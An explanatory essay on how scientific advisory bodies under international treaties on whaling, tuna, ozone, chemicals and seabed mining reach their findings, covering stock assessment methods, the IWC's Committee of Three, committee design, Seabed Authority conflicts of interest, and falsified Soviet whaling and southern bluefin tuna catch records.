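# Scientific advisory bodies under international treaties: how they reach their findings and how reliable those findings have been

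## What treaty science bodies do and what makes an assessment reliable

Scientific advisory bodies under international treaties are standing committees, panels or organisations that tell governments what the evidence shows about something those governments share, such as a whale population, a tuna fishery, the ozone layer or a chemical that crosses borders. They report their findings to a meeting of member governments, which decides what members may catch, make, sell or release. The oldest of these bodies, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), dates from 1902 and advises on fish in the north-east Atlantic. Most of the others came after the Second World War, as states signed treaties on whaling, tuna, Antarctic waters, ozone and toxic chemicals.

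Governments both depend on this advice and help produce it. They supply much of the data, choose or propose many of the scientists and pay for much of the work, and their industries gain or lose depending on the result. For example, a country with a large tuna fleet reports its own catches to the committee that estimates how many tuna remain. Many of the older assessments (estimates of the state of a resource or risk, and of its likely future) can now be compared with later evidence, which helps show whether findings produced this way deserve trust.

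### Who decides and who advises

The division of labour is much the same across treaties. Member governments meet as a commission (called a "conference" or "meeting of the parties" under some treaties) to make decisions. A scientific body advises the commission but cannot bind anyone.

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) is a typical case. ICCAT says that every member government may have a seat on its scientific committee, which compiles fishing statistics, assesses tuna populations and advises on conservation measures. A panel of the commission may then turn the advice into a proposal. According to ISSF, a tuna conservation foundation, the commission can accept, reject or modify the proposal, and the outcome binds members unless they object. The advice can therefore fail to take effect because the commission departs from it or because a government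 opts out of the commission's decision.

Treaties usually tie decisions to science with a short phrase. Under Article 119 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must base their conservation measures for high-seas fish on "the best scientific evidence available", and must exchange catch and fishing-effort statistics through international organisations. The 1995 United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement repeats the phrase for fish that migrate widely or straddle national limits. The United Nations' *Background Paper* (1993), which UN lawyers prepared for the conference that produced that agreement, points out that Article 119 makes no particular state responsible for fixing the catch. Responsibility "simply rests with 'States'". Poor evidence satisfies the requirement where nothing better exists, and the requirement does not oblige a commission to adopt the number its scientists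 propose.

Under the firmer wording of the 1946 whaling convention, changes to the whaling rules "shall be based on scientific findings". Donovan and Hammond's *Scientific Committee Handbook* traces the creation of the whaling committee in 1950 partly to that clause. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, requires governments to review their controls at least every four years, based on available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels then have a year to report. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* reproduces the clause. The panels completed nine rounds between 1991 and mid-2026, and a tenth is due at the end of 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal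 Protocol operations* (2026).

Eight of the main bodies differ a good deal in form. For the bodies covering Atlantic tunas, southern bluefin tuna, Antarctic marine life and the seabed, the table gives the founding year of the parent organisation.

| Scientific body | Treaty | Founded | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Committee, International Whaling Commission | Whaling convention, 1946 | 1950 | Whales | Large committee of government nominees and invited scientists |
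| Standing Committee on Research and Statistics, ICCAT | Atlantic tunas convention, 1966 | 1969 | Atlantic tunas and similar fish | Committee open to every member government |
| Scientific Committee, Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna | Southern bluefin tuna convention, 1993 | 1994 | One tuna species | National scientists with an outside advisory panel |
| Scientific Committee for Antarctic marine life | Antarctic marine living resources convention, 1980 | 1982 | Krill, toothfish and the animals that depend on them | One scientifically qualified representative per member |
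| ICES | ICES convention, 1964 | 1902 | Fish and ecosystems, mainly in the north-east Atlantic | Separate organisation that advises governments and commissions on request |
| Assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1989 | Ozone layer, effects of its loss, substitute chemicals | Three expert panels |
| Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee | Stockholm Convention, 2001 | 2005 | Long-lived toxic chemicals | Committee of experts whom governments designate |
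| Legal and Technical Commission, International Seabed Authority | Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982 | 1994 | Deep-sea mining | Experts whom the Authority's council elects |

These bodies differ in size and remit as well as form. The whaling committee had 11 members in 1954 and later grew to as many as 200, according to the International Whaling Commission's *History and Purpose*. ICCAT's committee advises on specific conservation measures, whereas the terms of reference of the Montreal Protocol's technology panel bar it from recommending policy.

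Two bodies that often appear beside these eight were not created by treaty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began in 1988 under two UN agencies, four years before governments adopted the climate convention, and the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI by resolution in 2025. The IPCC is included because the climate treaty relies on its assessments. The treaty has its own scientific body, but the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Information on the Processes and Operations of Scientific Bodies of Rio Conventions* (2007) describes that body as a gathering of government representatives who link other bodies' assessments to the negotiators' needs. Orangias (2022), in *The Nexus between International Law and Science*, defines a scientific expert body as a group of experts who systematically produce or assess evidence, a definition that fits the IPCC but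 not the treaty's own body. The AI panel is included because its position resembles that of tuna scientists. Its members will report to governments with large stakes in the subject, and companies hold much of the data on the systems they will report on.

### How a fish stock assessment works

Half of the bodies in the table deal with fish. Unlike assessments of chemicals and climate, fisheries assessments estimate the same quantity for the same population year after year. A stock is a fish or whale population that managers treat as one unit. Nobody can count a stock, so scientists take several partial records and look for the population history that fits them all.

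Fish stock assessments start with the catch record. Governments report how many tonnes their fleets landed, and scientists add estimates for fish that crews threw back or did not declare. Scientists also use surveys, in which a research ship tows the same type of net through the same waters each year. The net catches an unknown fraction of the fish there, so the survey gives only a relative measure. If the survey catch halves, the stock has probably halved too. Tuna range too widely for these surveys, so tuna scientists rely heavily on catch per unit effort, such as the number of fish caught per thousand hooks. This index is rougher because skippers go where the fish are and buy better equipment over time. Finally, scientists use the ages of the fish. Many fish form yearly rings in their ear bones, and technicians who read the rings in a sample can convert a total catch into numbers of fish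 at each age.

Ages matter because they let scientists follow a cohort, the fish born in one year, through its life. Members of a cohort die from fishing or from natural causes. If F is the rate of death from fishing and M the rate from everything else, then over one year:

survivors = starting number × e^−(F + M)

catch = F / (F + M) × (starting number − survivors)

With M at 0.2 and F at 0.4, about 549,000 of a million three-year-old fish reach age four. Of the 451,000 that die, two-thirds, or about 301,000, are caught. Scientists start with the catch and work backwards to the original number. If boats have taken half a million fish from one cohort between the ages of three and ten, that cohort must have held at least half a million fish at age three, plus all those that died naturally. A computer model searches for the starting numbers and fishing rates that best reproduce both the catches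 at each age and the trend in the surveys. The natural death rate is very hard to measure, and many assessments assume a value for it. A higher assumed value implies that there were more fish to begin with.

The backward sum is complete only for cohorts that have largely died out. Fish that entered the fishery last year have almost no catch history, so their estimate rests mostly on the latest survey. This makes the estimate for the most recent year the least certain, even though next year's catch limit is based on it. Estimates for any given year change as more data arrive, and scientists call repeated changes in the same direction retrospective bias.

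Scientists calculate the biomass of the breeding stock by multiplying the number of mature fish at each age by their average weight and adding the results. They compare this figure with a reference point, a level that triggers a change in the advice. The usual starting point is Article 119, which requires states to keep or restore stocks at levels that can produce the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that can be taken indefinitely. An unfished stock has no surplus to catch because deaths cancel out births and growth. In the simplest models, the surplus is greatest when the stock is at half its unfished biomass. Article 119 also qualifies the target by "relevant environmental and economic factors", which leaves room for disagreements that surveys cannot settle.

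The last step turns the biomass estimate into a catch limit. A rule that protects a depleted stock by lowering the percentage fleets may take also magnifies errors in the estimate. In an invented example, a commission lets fleets take 20 per cent of the breeding stock each year when it is at least 100,000 tonnes, and lowers the percentage in proportion when the stock is smaller. If scientists estimate 80,000 tonnes, the share falls to 16 per cent and the catch limit is 12,800 tonnes. If the stock is really 60,000 tonnes, the limit should have been 12 per cent, or 7,200 tonnes. An estimate one-third too high has made the limit 78 per cent too high, and fleets that obey it will take 21 per cent of a depleted stock, a larger share than the rule permits for a healthy one.

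Advisory bodies on ozone and chemicals do a different kind of work. The Montreal Protocol's science panel, for instance, draws on hundreds of researchers to review the state of the ozone layer, while its technology panel examines substitutes, emissions and requests for exemptions. A forecast that a chemical's concentration will fall, or that industry can do without it by some date, can still turn out right or wrong, even though there is no single yearly number to compare with a later one.

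### Three meanings of "reliable"

Calling an assessment reliable can mean that it was accurate, that it stated its uncertainty openly, or that it was independent of anyone's interests. An assessment can have one of these qualities and lack the others.

Accuracy means how close an assessment came to what was later found. Ozone assessments can be checked against later direct measurements of the atmosphere. A fish stock assessment can only be checked against a hindcast, which is a newer model's estimate of the biomass in the earlier year. The hindcast uses later data on how the cohorts turned out, but it may share assumptions with the original assessment. If both models use the same wrong natural death rate, they can agree and both be far from the truth, so agreement with a hindcast is weaker evidence than agreement with a measurement. A large gap between the original estimate and the hindcast,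 however, is good evidence that something went wrong.

A scientific body is honest about uncertainty when the range it gives around an estimate reflects how far off the estimate could be. If it publishes 90 per cent ranges for twenty fish stocks, about eighteen of the later values should fall inside them. An estimate of "between 40,000 and 120,000 tonnes" may be honest and still be of little help to a commission that must set a single catch limit. If a committee instead states 80,000 tonnes with no range and the figure proves correct, it was lucky and still left out the uncertainty.

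Governments can use that sort of honesty about uncertainty to justify inaction. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) reviewed six environmental regimes and found that governments often exploited weak or disputed evidence early in negotiations. In the first years of the European agreements on acid rain and on North Sea pollution, the United Kingdom argued that no action was necessary because the science was inconclusive. Scientists who expect that response have a reason to understate their doubts.

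Independence means that the finding would have been the same had different parties stood to gain from it. It is the hardest of the three qualities to test, because nobody can rerun an assessment with the interests reversed. One indirect test is whether scientists take the same positions as their governments. Morishita and Goodman claim that this happened in the whaling committee, and that national positions and advocacy polarised the debate and kept the scientists from giving consensus advice on important questions. The two worked for Japan's Fisheries Agency and for a Japanese whale research institute, so they were not neutral themselves. Andresen and colleagues say instead that the overwhelming majority of the committee's scientists accepted that sustainable commercial whaling was possible, that a handful opposed it, and that the commission would not listen. Both accounts describe interests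 and values influencing the process, but they differ on whether the science itself was damaged or only its reception. An outsider cannot settle that from the commission's decisions alone.

### Reliable and ignored, followed and wrong

A commission's response to scientific advice is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Decades before there was a whaling convention, ICES warned that whalers were taking too many large whales, but the whaling nations ignored the warning and catches rose. Andresen and colleagues note that scientists have long agreed on how severe biodiversity losses are, yet the losses have grown.

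A commission can also go further than its scientists advise. In 1982 the whaling commission set commercial catch limits at zero, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. The California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010) describes how public anger at commercial whaling helped build the three-quarters majority needed to change the whaling rules. The moratorium provided for a review by 1990 "based upon the best scientific advice". Of the treaties quoted above, the whaling treaty has the firmest scientific wording, which suggests that such wording has little effect once governments disagree about values.

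In the review by Andresen and colleagues, ozone is the only global case in which decisions followed the science. They credit the panels but give more weight to circumstances: few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, a fund helped poorer countries comply, and the United States pushed for strong rules. The treaty's success therefore does not by itself prove that the panels' forecasts were accurate, which has to be judged by comparing the forecasts with what happened.

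Governments have also followed advice that was wrong. The best-known example is mainly national, though the method was the same as in treaty fisheries. For much of the 1980s, Canada set catch limits for northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, broadly in line with its scientists' advice. Later estimates showed that the assessments had greatly overestimated the stock, so fleets fishing within the limits were taking a much larger share than intended. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992.

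## Choosing the members and who pays them

The scientists who overestimated Canada's northern cod worked for the government department that managed the fishery. Because a treaty involves many governments, it allows more choice about who selects and employs the scientists and who pays for their work. The UN Environment Programme's *Institutional arrangements and rules of procedure for sessions of the plenary* (2023), written for governments designing a new panel on chemicals and waste, compares five existing bodies, including the IPCC and the Montreal Protocol's panels. Their decision-making bodies differed most in their membership. Some consisted of government representatives and others of experts serving in a personal capacity, taking no instructions from a government or employer. Fisheries commissions have also tried employing permanent scientific staff and contracting outside organisations.

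### Who picks the scientists and who employs them

ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, relies mostly on scientists from national delegations, whose home institutes usually pay their salaries. The commission gets a lot of work for little money from people who know their country's boats and records well. A government will also find it harder to dismiss an assessment that its own scientists helped write. However, a country with a large fleet and a well-funded institute can send several modellers, while a poor coastal state may send one person or nobody. A delegate who works for a fisheries ministry also has reason to worry about how the ministry will react to the result.

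The Antarctic marine living resources convention reduces this imbalance by giving each member a single representative on its scientific committee, who may bring advisers. The committee normally advises by consensus, so any delegation can block agreement. When that happens, the committee reports all the views to the commission.

Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lived toxic chemicals, the conference of the parties appoints a review committee of 31 experts in assessing or managing chemicals, with a set number of seats for each UN region. This prevents any country from packing the committee with its own experts, and the committee is small enough to review the evidence on a chemical in detail. But governments nominate every member, and most of the treaty's parties have no expert on the committee at any given time. *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance*, a book based on interviews,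 documents and observation of meetings, examines a series of the committee's votes on whether to ban the pesticide endosulfan. It argues that a committee working on a global scale cannot escape political pressure, even though science committees present their members as disinterested and insulated from politics.

Some commissions employ their own scientists, including the International Pacific Halibut Commission, which Canada and the United States founded in 1923, and the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission in the eastern Pacific. These scientists answer to the commission's director instead of a ministry at home and can keep the same survey going for decades. Member governments still control the budget. The halibut commission covers much of the cost of its main survey by selling the fish that the survey catches, so it has less money for research when halibut are scarce or cheap. A single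 in-house team can also repeat mistakes for years, which is why the halibut commission has a board of outside scientists to review its work.

Other commissions buy their science from an outside provider. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission gets most of its tuna assessments from the Pacific Community, an intergovernmental organisation based in New Caledonia. The Pacific Community has a permanent team of modellers and a collection of regional data that few small island states could afford alone. It is only partly an outsider, because its members include the island states that earn much of their income by selling tuna fleets access to their waters. China, Japan and South Korea, which own many of the boats, are not members.

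The European Union, several governments and the north-east Atlantic fisheries commission pay ICES for advice under agreements. A committee with one member from each ICES country approves the advice. The agreements give the scientists some independence from these clients, but most of the scientists who do the assessments work for national institutes, so governments still pay their salaries.

A commission can also invite individual experts, as the southern bluefin tuna commission did for its outside advisory panel. Some bodies, like the UN panel on AI, consist entirely of people serving in a personal capacity. Governments have less influence over a professor paid by a foreign university, but they can still decide whom to invite, what to ask and how much money to provide. Those decisions mattered a great deal at the whaling commission in the 1960s.

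### The Committee of Three

By 1960 the whaling commission's scientists had spent six years failing to agree on how many whales fleets could safely kill in the Antarctic. Holt, one of the outside experts the commission brought in, describes what followed in detail in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*. National commissioners named the members of the existing scientific committee, and Holt argues that it therefore never gave independent advice.

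The commission set a single catch limit for four species, measured in "blue whale units". Whaling companies had devised the unit in the 1930s, based on how much oil each species yielded. One blue whale counted as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The official rules set the limit at 15,000 units for 1962–63 and later seasons (reproduced in FCDO 1961, the British foreign ministry's treaty archive). Fleets could fill that limit with 15,000 blue whales, 30,000 fin whales, 90,000 sei whales or any mixture. The unit therefore gave no protection to a species that was becoming rare. Fin whales kept the fleets in business, and crews could still take any remaining blue whales they came across.

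Senior scientists from Britain, Norway and the United States proposed the first limit, 16,000 units, in 1944 without knowing how many whales there were, so it was close to a guess. By 1954 the commission's scientists thought 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable. But they recommended 14,500, a choice Holt calls "playing politics", because they expected the commission to refuse a larger cut.

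The Dutch scientist on the committee, E. J. Slijper, would not fully endorse even that figure. In 1956 a population study by the Norwegian P. Ottestad convinced the other scientists that fin whales were declining sharply. Slijper replied that the evidence was too weak to support any recommendation. The others had estimated death rates partly from the whales' ages, which they read from rings in the waxy ear plugs. Slijper wanted to check those readings first by marking young whales. In 1957 the majority warned that catches were dangerously high but did not propose a number. It did the same in 1958, when the Netherlands asked the commission to raise the limit to 16,000 units.

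Slijper's doubts suited the Dutch whaling industry, which had only one factory ship and so could not absorb a cut by withdrawing one ship and running the others. In the 1990s critics accused him of dishonesty. Holt found only slight circumstantial evidence for this, and noted that Slijper had brought more scientific material to the 1954 meeting than anyone else. Slijper was also right to question the ages. Scientists later discovered that the ear-plug readings had made fin and blue whales seem half their true age. His objection to the method was reasonable, but it helped to delay the correct conclusion that fin whales were declining. According to Holt, the correct ages would have greatly strengthened the case for a decline.

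The commission nearly collapsed soon afterwards. All five countries with Antarctic fleets (Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union) objected to the 14,500-unit limit, so it went back up to 15,000. Norway and the Netherlands left in 1959 because the five could not agree on how to share the catch. In June 1960 Britain suggested appointing three specialists in population dynamics (the mathematics of how animal numbers change) from countries without Antarctic fleets. The specialists would estimate how many whales fleets could take from each stock without reducing it, and report within a year. The commission declared that it would bring the catch limit into line with their findings by 31 July 1964.

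No member voted against the plan, but Japan supported it only in principle, because the new committee's report would not have to pass through the existing scientific committee. The drafters had left that step out so that the three members could work with the national scientists without needing their approval. The appointments took until March 1961. The members were Douglas Chapman of the United States, K. R. Allen of New Zealand and Holt, who was British but acceptable because he worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

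The three began with a two-week meeting in Rome with scientists from seven countries, and had the existing records, more than a million items, put onto punch cards for a computer. They used catches per day of hunting, the ages of the dead whales, and the recovery of numbered marks that researchers had fired into living ones. Scientists can estimate the size of a stock from the change in daily catches. If fleets remove 10,000 more whales than births replace, and the daily catch then falls by a tenth, there were about 100,000 whales to begin with. The ages and marks help show how fast whales are dying. Scientists can then estimate the catch that would keep the stock level by subtracting the number of adults that die naturally each year from the number of young whales that join the stock.

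A shortage of money soon delayed the study by at least a year. The whaling countries were supposed to provide £8,000 for a second joint meeting but did not authorise it in time. Holt remarks that the commission was not yet used to paying for scientific advice. Its subscriptions did not help, because a country with no whaling industry paid almost as much as one whose companies were making large profits.

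Governments received the final report before the commission's meeting in July 1963. *Some developments in Antarctic whaling, 1962–64*, an article from the time, calls this the most significant event of those years. The three scientists found that blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. Fleets could take about 5,000 fin whales a year, or 2,500 blue whale units, without reducing the stock, but would have to take far fewer for it to recover. If whaling continued without limit for one more season and then stopped completely, fin whales would need about 11 years to recover enough to support a catch of 20,000 a year. If catches stayed above 5,000, fin whales would be close to extinction in 10 to 20 years. The scientists could not give a figure for sei whales. They also urged the commission to abandon the blue whale unit, but it refused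 on the grounds that no other system was practical.

Japan and the Soviet Union proposed a limit of 10,000 units for the next season, and the commission accepted it. Many commissioners who preferred 4,000 voted for the higher figure because they expected the whaling countries to object to anything lower, which would have brought back the limit of 15,000. The new limit did not restrain the fleets, which hunted almost to the end of the season and caught only 8,429 units. According to Holt's figures, the limit moved slowly toward the advice in the following years.

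| Antarctic season | Catch limit (blue whale units) | What the scientists advised or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | 10,000 | Fin whales could sustain about 2,500; no estimate for sei whales |
| 1964–65 | None; the whaling countries proposed a voluntary 8,000 | No change to the fin whale estimate |
| 1965–66 | 4,500 | About 2,500, unless governments bound themselves to further cuts |
| 1966–67 | 3,500 | Less than 3,000, to let fin whales recover |
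| 1967–68 | 3,200 | Fin and sei whales together could sustain 3,100 to 3,600 |

By 1964 the dispute was no longer mainly scientific. Japanese scientists had much higher estimates of the sustainable fin whale catch, but even these were below the limit in force. The countries that opposed deep cuts argued that the treaty required the commission to consider the whaling industry's interests. Johan Ruud, the Norwegian who chaired the scientific committee, resigned because the commission kept ignoring its advice. The 1965 limit was the first major cut, and a British minister told Parliament that it was "welcome evidence of the determination of the Commission" (Hansard, 1965). The commission did not bring the limit within the range that scientists thought sustainable until its decision for 1966–67, six years after governments had asked for the study and two years after their own deadline.

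The outside experts had given the commission a clear number and made it hard to keep claiming that the evidence was too uncertain. But they could not make governments act on that number, and they depended on whaling countries for money and catch records. Even their bleak estimates were too optimistic, since Holt writes that blue, fin and sei whales had declined much further than anyone then realised.

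FAO took over the assessments after the committee finished its work, but announced in 1969 that it was withdrawing. The scientists were still divided along national lines. In 1971 Japanese scientists estimated that fleets could safely take 1,950 to 2,300 blue whale units of fin whales, while most of the others estimated 1,100 and the Soviet scientists wanted the committee to recommend a figure in between. The commission finally replaced the blue whale unit with separate limits for each species in the 1972–73 season.

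### Evidence from comparing committees

The whaling committee is one case, and few researchers have compared treaty committees systematically. Governments have signed more than 2,800 environmental treaties since 1945, and many of these set up a scientific committee, according to the research project *From negotiators to scientists*. In *Advisors to environmental treaty members*, Fournier used documents to compare the design of over 40 such committees. She looked at how varied their members were and whether scientists worked back and forth with policymakers or simply handed over a finished report. Both differed widely from treaty to treaty. She did not test which designs produce better advice.

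In *Leveraging windows of opportunity for expertise to matter in global environmental governance*, Velander and De Donà (2024) studied the Science-Policy Interface of the UN desertification convention. They interviewed 28 members, observers, officials and government delegates between 2017 and 2022 and watched negotiations at a conference in 2022. The convention's original science committee was open to all member governments and filled up with government representatives rather than scientists. After several attempts to improve it, governments created the Interface in 2013. Its 25 members are five officers of the original committee, five scientists chosen by region, ten independent scientists chosen through an open call, and five observers from civil society and international organisations.

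The people interviewed thought the Interface's small size made it easier to manage and gave scientists better access to decision-makers. They also valued its two-year work programmes and the regular reviews that let it correct its procedures. Most of all, they liked having scientists and officials in the same room. One scientist said officials could point out at once when a passage made no sense to them, whereas people writing larger assessments had to wait for a formal review. Velander and De Donà credit this arrangement with helping to get the Interface's work on "land degradation neutrality", the goal of keeping the amount and quality of productive land stable, into the convention's decisions.

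Governments still controlled the Interface's mandate and money, and some criticised it when it went beyond what they had asked for. Three people said that some countries with high deforestation had altered the language of technical reports to suit their own aims. The scientists learned to avoid controversial subjects such as land ownership. Close contact with governments is therefore a mixed benefit, because a body can gain influence by leaving out what they do not want to hear. Velander and De Donà measured influence on decisions and did not check whether the reports were correct. Many of their interviewees belonged to the Interface or worked closely with it, so they may have judged it favourably.

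UNEP describes using two oversight bodies to keep political balance from crowding out expertise. One handles administration and can give each region an equal number of seats, while the other oversees the science and its members can be chosen for their knowledge. Some panels already work this way. A single body makes coordination easier, but its members have to be good at both jobs.

### Conflicts of interest at the Seabed Authority

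The choice of members matters even more when a scientific body helps to decide who gets a contract. The Legal and Technical Commission of the International Seabed Authority reviews applications to explore or mine the seabed beyond national waters. If it recommends approval, the Authority's council can reject the application only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of the council's voting groups. The commission members who review applications also draft mining rules and advise on environmental protection.

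The Law of the Sea Convention provides for 15 members on the commission, but the council elected 41 for the term from 2023 to 2027. Governments nominate the candidates. Article 163 forbids members to have a financial interest in seabed exploration or mining. This rules out someone who owns shares in a mining company, but it is less clear whether it rules out a scientist whose employer holds an exploration contract. Germany's geological survey and France's ocean research institute both hold such contracts, and governments have nominated people from agencies of this kind. Few people know the deep seabed well, and many of them learned about it on expeditions that contractors paid for, so excluding them all would remove much of the knowledge the commission needs.

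The commission meets in private unless it decides otherwise. Defenders of this practice point out that applicants submit surveys showing where the richest deposits lie, which competitors could use, and that companies might disclose less if they feared a leak. Article 163 therefore forbids members to reveal trade secrets, even after they leave office. The risk of leaks is a good reason to protect ore maps and machine designs but a weak one for closing a discussion of environmental damage, because the convention says that data needed to write environmental rules are not proprietary, apart from equipment designs. When a whole meeting is closed, outsiders cannot see how members weighed the evidence or whether someone with a conflict of interest stepped aside.

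This became more pressing in April 2025, when The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority, applied to the United States for permission to mine outside the Authority's system. In July the council asked the commission to investigate whether contractors were meeting their obligations. Many of the governments that nominate commission members also sponsor contractors. The members elected in 2022 are due to serve until the end of 2027. The commission could publish its members' declarations of interest, a record of who withdrew from each discussion, and its reasons for each environmental recommendation without revealing commercial secrets.

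## Getting data the parties have not distorted

If governments send a scientific body false data, it will give bad advice even if its members have no conflicts of interest and make no mistakes. Few treaty bodies can collect enough data themselves to detect false reports, and an AI panel may have the same difficulty with records that companies hold.

### How a false catch report misleads a sound model

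A simple model of a fish stock shows how this happens:

B(next) = B + rB(1 − B/K) − C

B is this year's biomass, C is the catch, K is the biomass the stock would reach without fishing, and r is the rate at which a small stock grows. Suppose r is 0.4, K is 1,000 tonnes and B is 500 tonnes. The stock then grows by 0.4 × 500 × (1 − 500/1,000), or 100 tonnes. If governments report a catch of 100 tonnes, the model gives 500 tonnes again next year, and the scientists advise that fishing can continue at that level.

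If the fleets took 150 tonnes a year, the stock would fall to 450 tonnes in the first year and about 399 in the second. Growth slows as the stock shrinks, so the same catch would wipe it out in the eighth year, while the model would still show 500 tonnes. A research survey would reveal the error, which the equation cannot, because the survey catch would drop by about a fifth in two years. Tuna scientists instead use catch per unit effort, which comes from the same logbooks as the catch figures.

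Under-reporting does less harm if the unreported share of the catch has always been the same. Suppose fleets have always reported two-thirds of what they take. Scientists who fit the model to those reports and to a survey will estimate that the unfished stock was 667 tonnes and that 333 tonnes remain. Both figures will be a third too low, but the scientists will still be right that half the stock is left. They will recommend a catch of 67 tonnes. Fleets that still report two-thirds of their catch will reach that limit when they have taken 100 tonnes, which is the amount the real stock can replace.

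The errors stop cancelling out when the share of the catch that fleets report changes. If fleets start reporting only half their catch, the limit of 67 tonnes allows a real catch of 133 tonnes, a third more than the stock can replace. The survey will show a decline that the reported catches do not explain, and scientists may blame it on a few years of poor breeding. Such a change is likely because a stricter limit gives crews more reason to hide fish.

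Rudd and Branch, in *Does Unreported Catch Lead to Overfishing*, tested the effects of misreported catches on a simulated fishery, where they knew the true size of the stock. They compared accurate reports with constant over- or under-reporting, and with reporting that improved or worsened over time. According to the University of Washington's *Missing fish catch data not necessarily a problem new study says* (2016), managers could still fish the simulated stock sustainably when the misreporting was constant. A real committee rarely knows whether misreporting is constant. The result also requires that the assessment use only relative measures of abundance. If scientists estimate a stock from how many tagged fish boats return, and some crews secretly keep tagged fish, the low number of returns will make the stock look larger than it is.

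### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union sent false catch records to the whaling commission for about 30 years. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, used formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists to work out the real catches. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, although their figures for individual species add up to about 177,000 unreported whales. Most of the unreported whales were caught in the Antarctic.

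| Soviet catch in the Antarctic, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Blue whales, including pygmy blue whales | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sei whales | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Soviet planners set production targets without considering how many whales were left, and often made one year's catch the next year's target. Crews who met their targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary. Two fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in Antarctic waters between 1959 and 1961. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand then closed because they could not find enough whales.

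The Committee of Three, the outside experts who assessed Antarctic whales in the early 1960s, could see that the Soviet records were wrong. Catch rates and average lengths fell steadily in every other country's data, but Holt recalled that the Soviet figures were "all over the place". A Soviet fleet captain told him not to waste too much time on them. The committee ignored most of the Soviet data on catch and effort, which protected its estimates of the trend, but it still could not work out how many whales were missing from the record. It noticed a sharp rise in humpback deaths south of Australia, and Ivashchenko and Clapham argue that large illegal catches were the only plausible explanation.

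Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reporting them as males. These false reports led the commission to conclude that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take the smaller females instead. This was harmful because females were already the more depleted sex.

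Other governments had reason to suspect Soviet cheating. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union increased its Antarctic fleets from two to four, although two could easily have caught its share. Soviet whalers also returned two metal marks that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but claimed to have found one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. Norwegian whaling companies discussed the cheating in 1960 but did not raise it at the commission, partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw from any agreement. The convention had no procedure for one country to report another's violations.

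Norway proposed international whaling observers in 1954, but they did not start work until 1972. The Soviet Union delayed the scheme by insisting on new national quotas first, and at one point said it would accept observers only from communist countries. In 1961, during this delay, a secret Soviet report put the share of the Antarctic catch that broke the rules at 60 per cent.

When the observer scheme finally began, Japan and the Soviet Union supplied the observers for each other's fleets. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time, and some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them. Soviet crews deceived other observers. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that hunters radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half-hour it took to cut up a whale. Soviet whalers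 killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

The Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov revealed the full story of the false Soviet whaling figures in 1994, only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) explains that several Soviet biologists had kept secret records, which researchers used to replace most of the false figures for the Southern Hemisphere. Later assessments could use the corrected figures, but these came decades too late for the catch limits that the false ones had influenced.

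### Southern bluefin tuna

Fishers had much more reason to hide their catches of southern bluefin tuna from 1989, when Australia, Japan and New Zealand cut their combined catch limit by about half. This was the first limit that restricted the catch of Japan's longliners, boats that set lines carrying thousands of hooks. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) describes the years of suspicion that followed. Polacheck and Davies both worked for the national science agency of Australia, which was a party to the dispute.

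In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in an area the Japanese government had closed to fishing, and identified 40 of them as Japanese. The flight covered a small area on a single day, so it could not show how much tuna was going unreported. Some scientists added an allowance for unreported catches to their assessments, while others used only the official figures. They could not agree on an amount, which deepened a dispute that was also about models.

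Better evidence came from Japan's fish markets. Japan buys nearly all the world's southern bluefin, and its wholesale markets record how much they sell at auction. In 2005 Australia presented an analysis showing that the markets had sold far more tuna than the official catches could explain. The two governments agreed to set up two independent reviews, one of the market figures and one of Australia's tuna farms.

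The market reviewers had to estimate how much tuna supermarkets bought directly, how often the same fish appeared in the records of two markets, and how much came from farms or foreign boats. They also had to allow for frozen tuna that dealers had stored for years. They could not agree on all these points, so they produced two estimates. Both showed a very large gap, which Polacheck and Davies put at about 178,000 tonnes for 1985 to 2005. From 1990 onward, the total unreported catch exceeded Japan's total reported catch, and in some years was more than twice as large. Both estimates showed little or no unreported catch before 1989, which suggests that the stricter limit was the cause. But if more tuna bypassed the markets than the reviewers assumed, the cheating may have started earlier.

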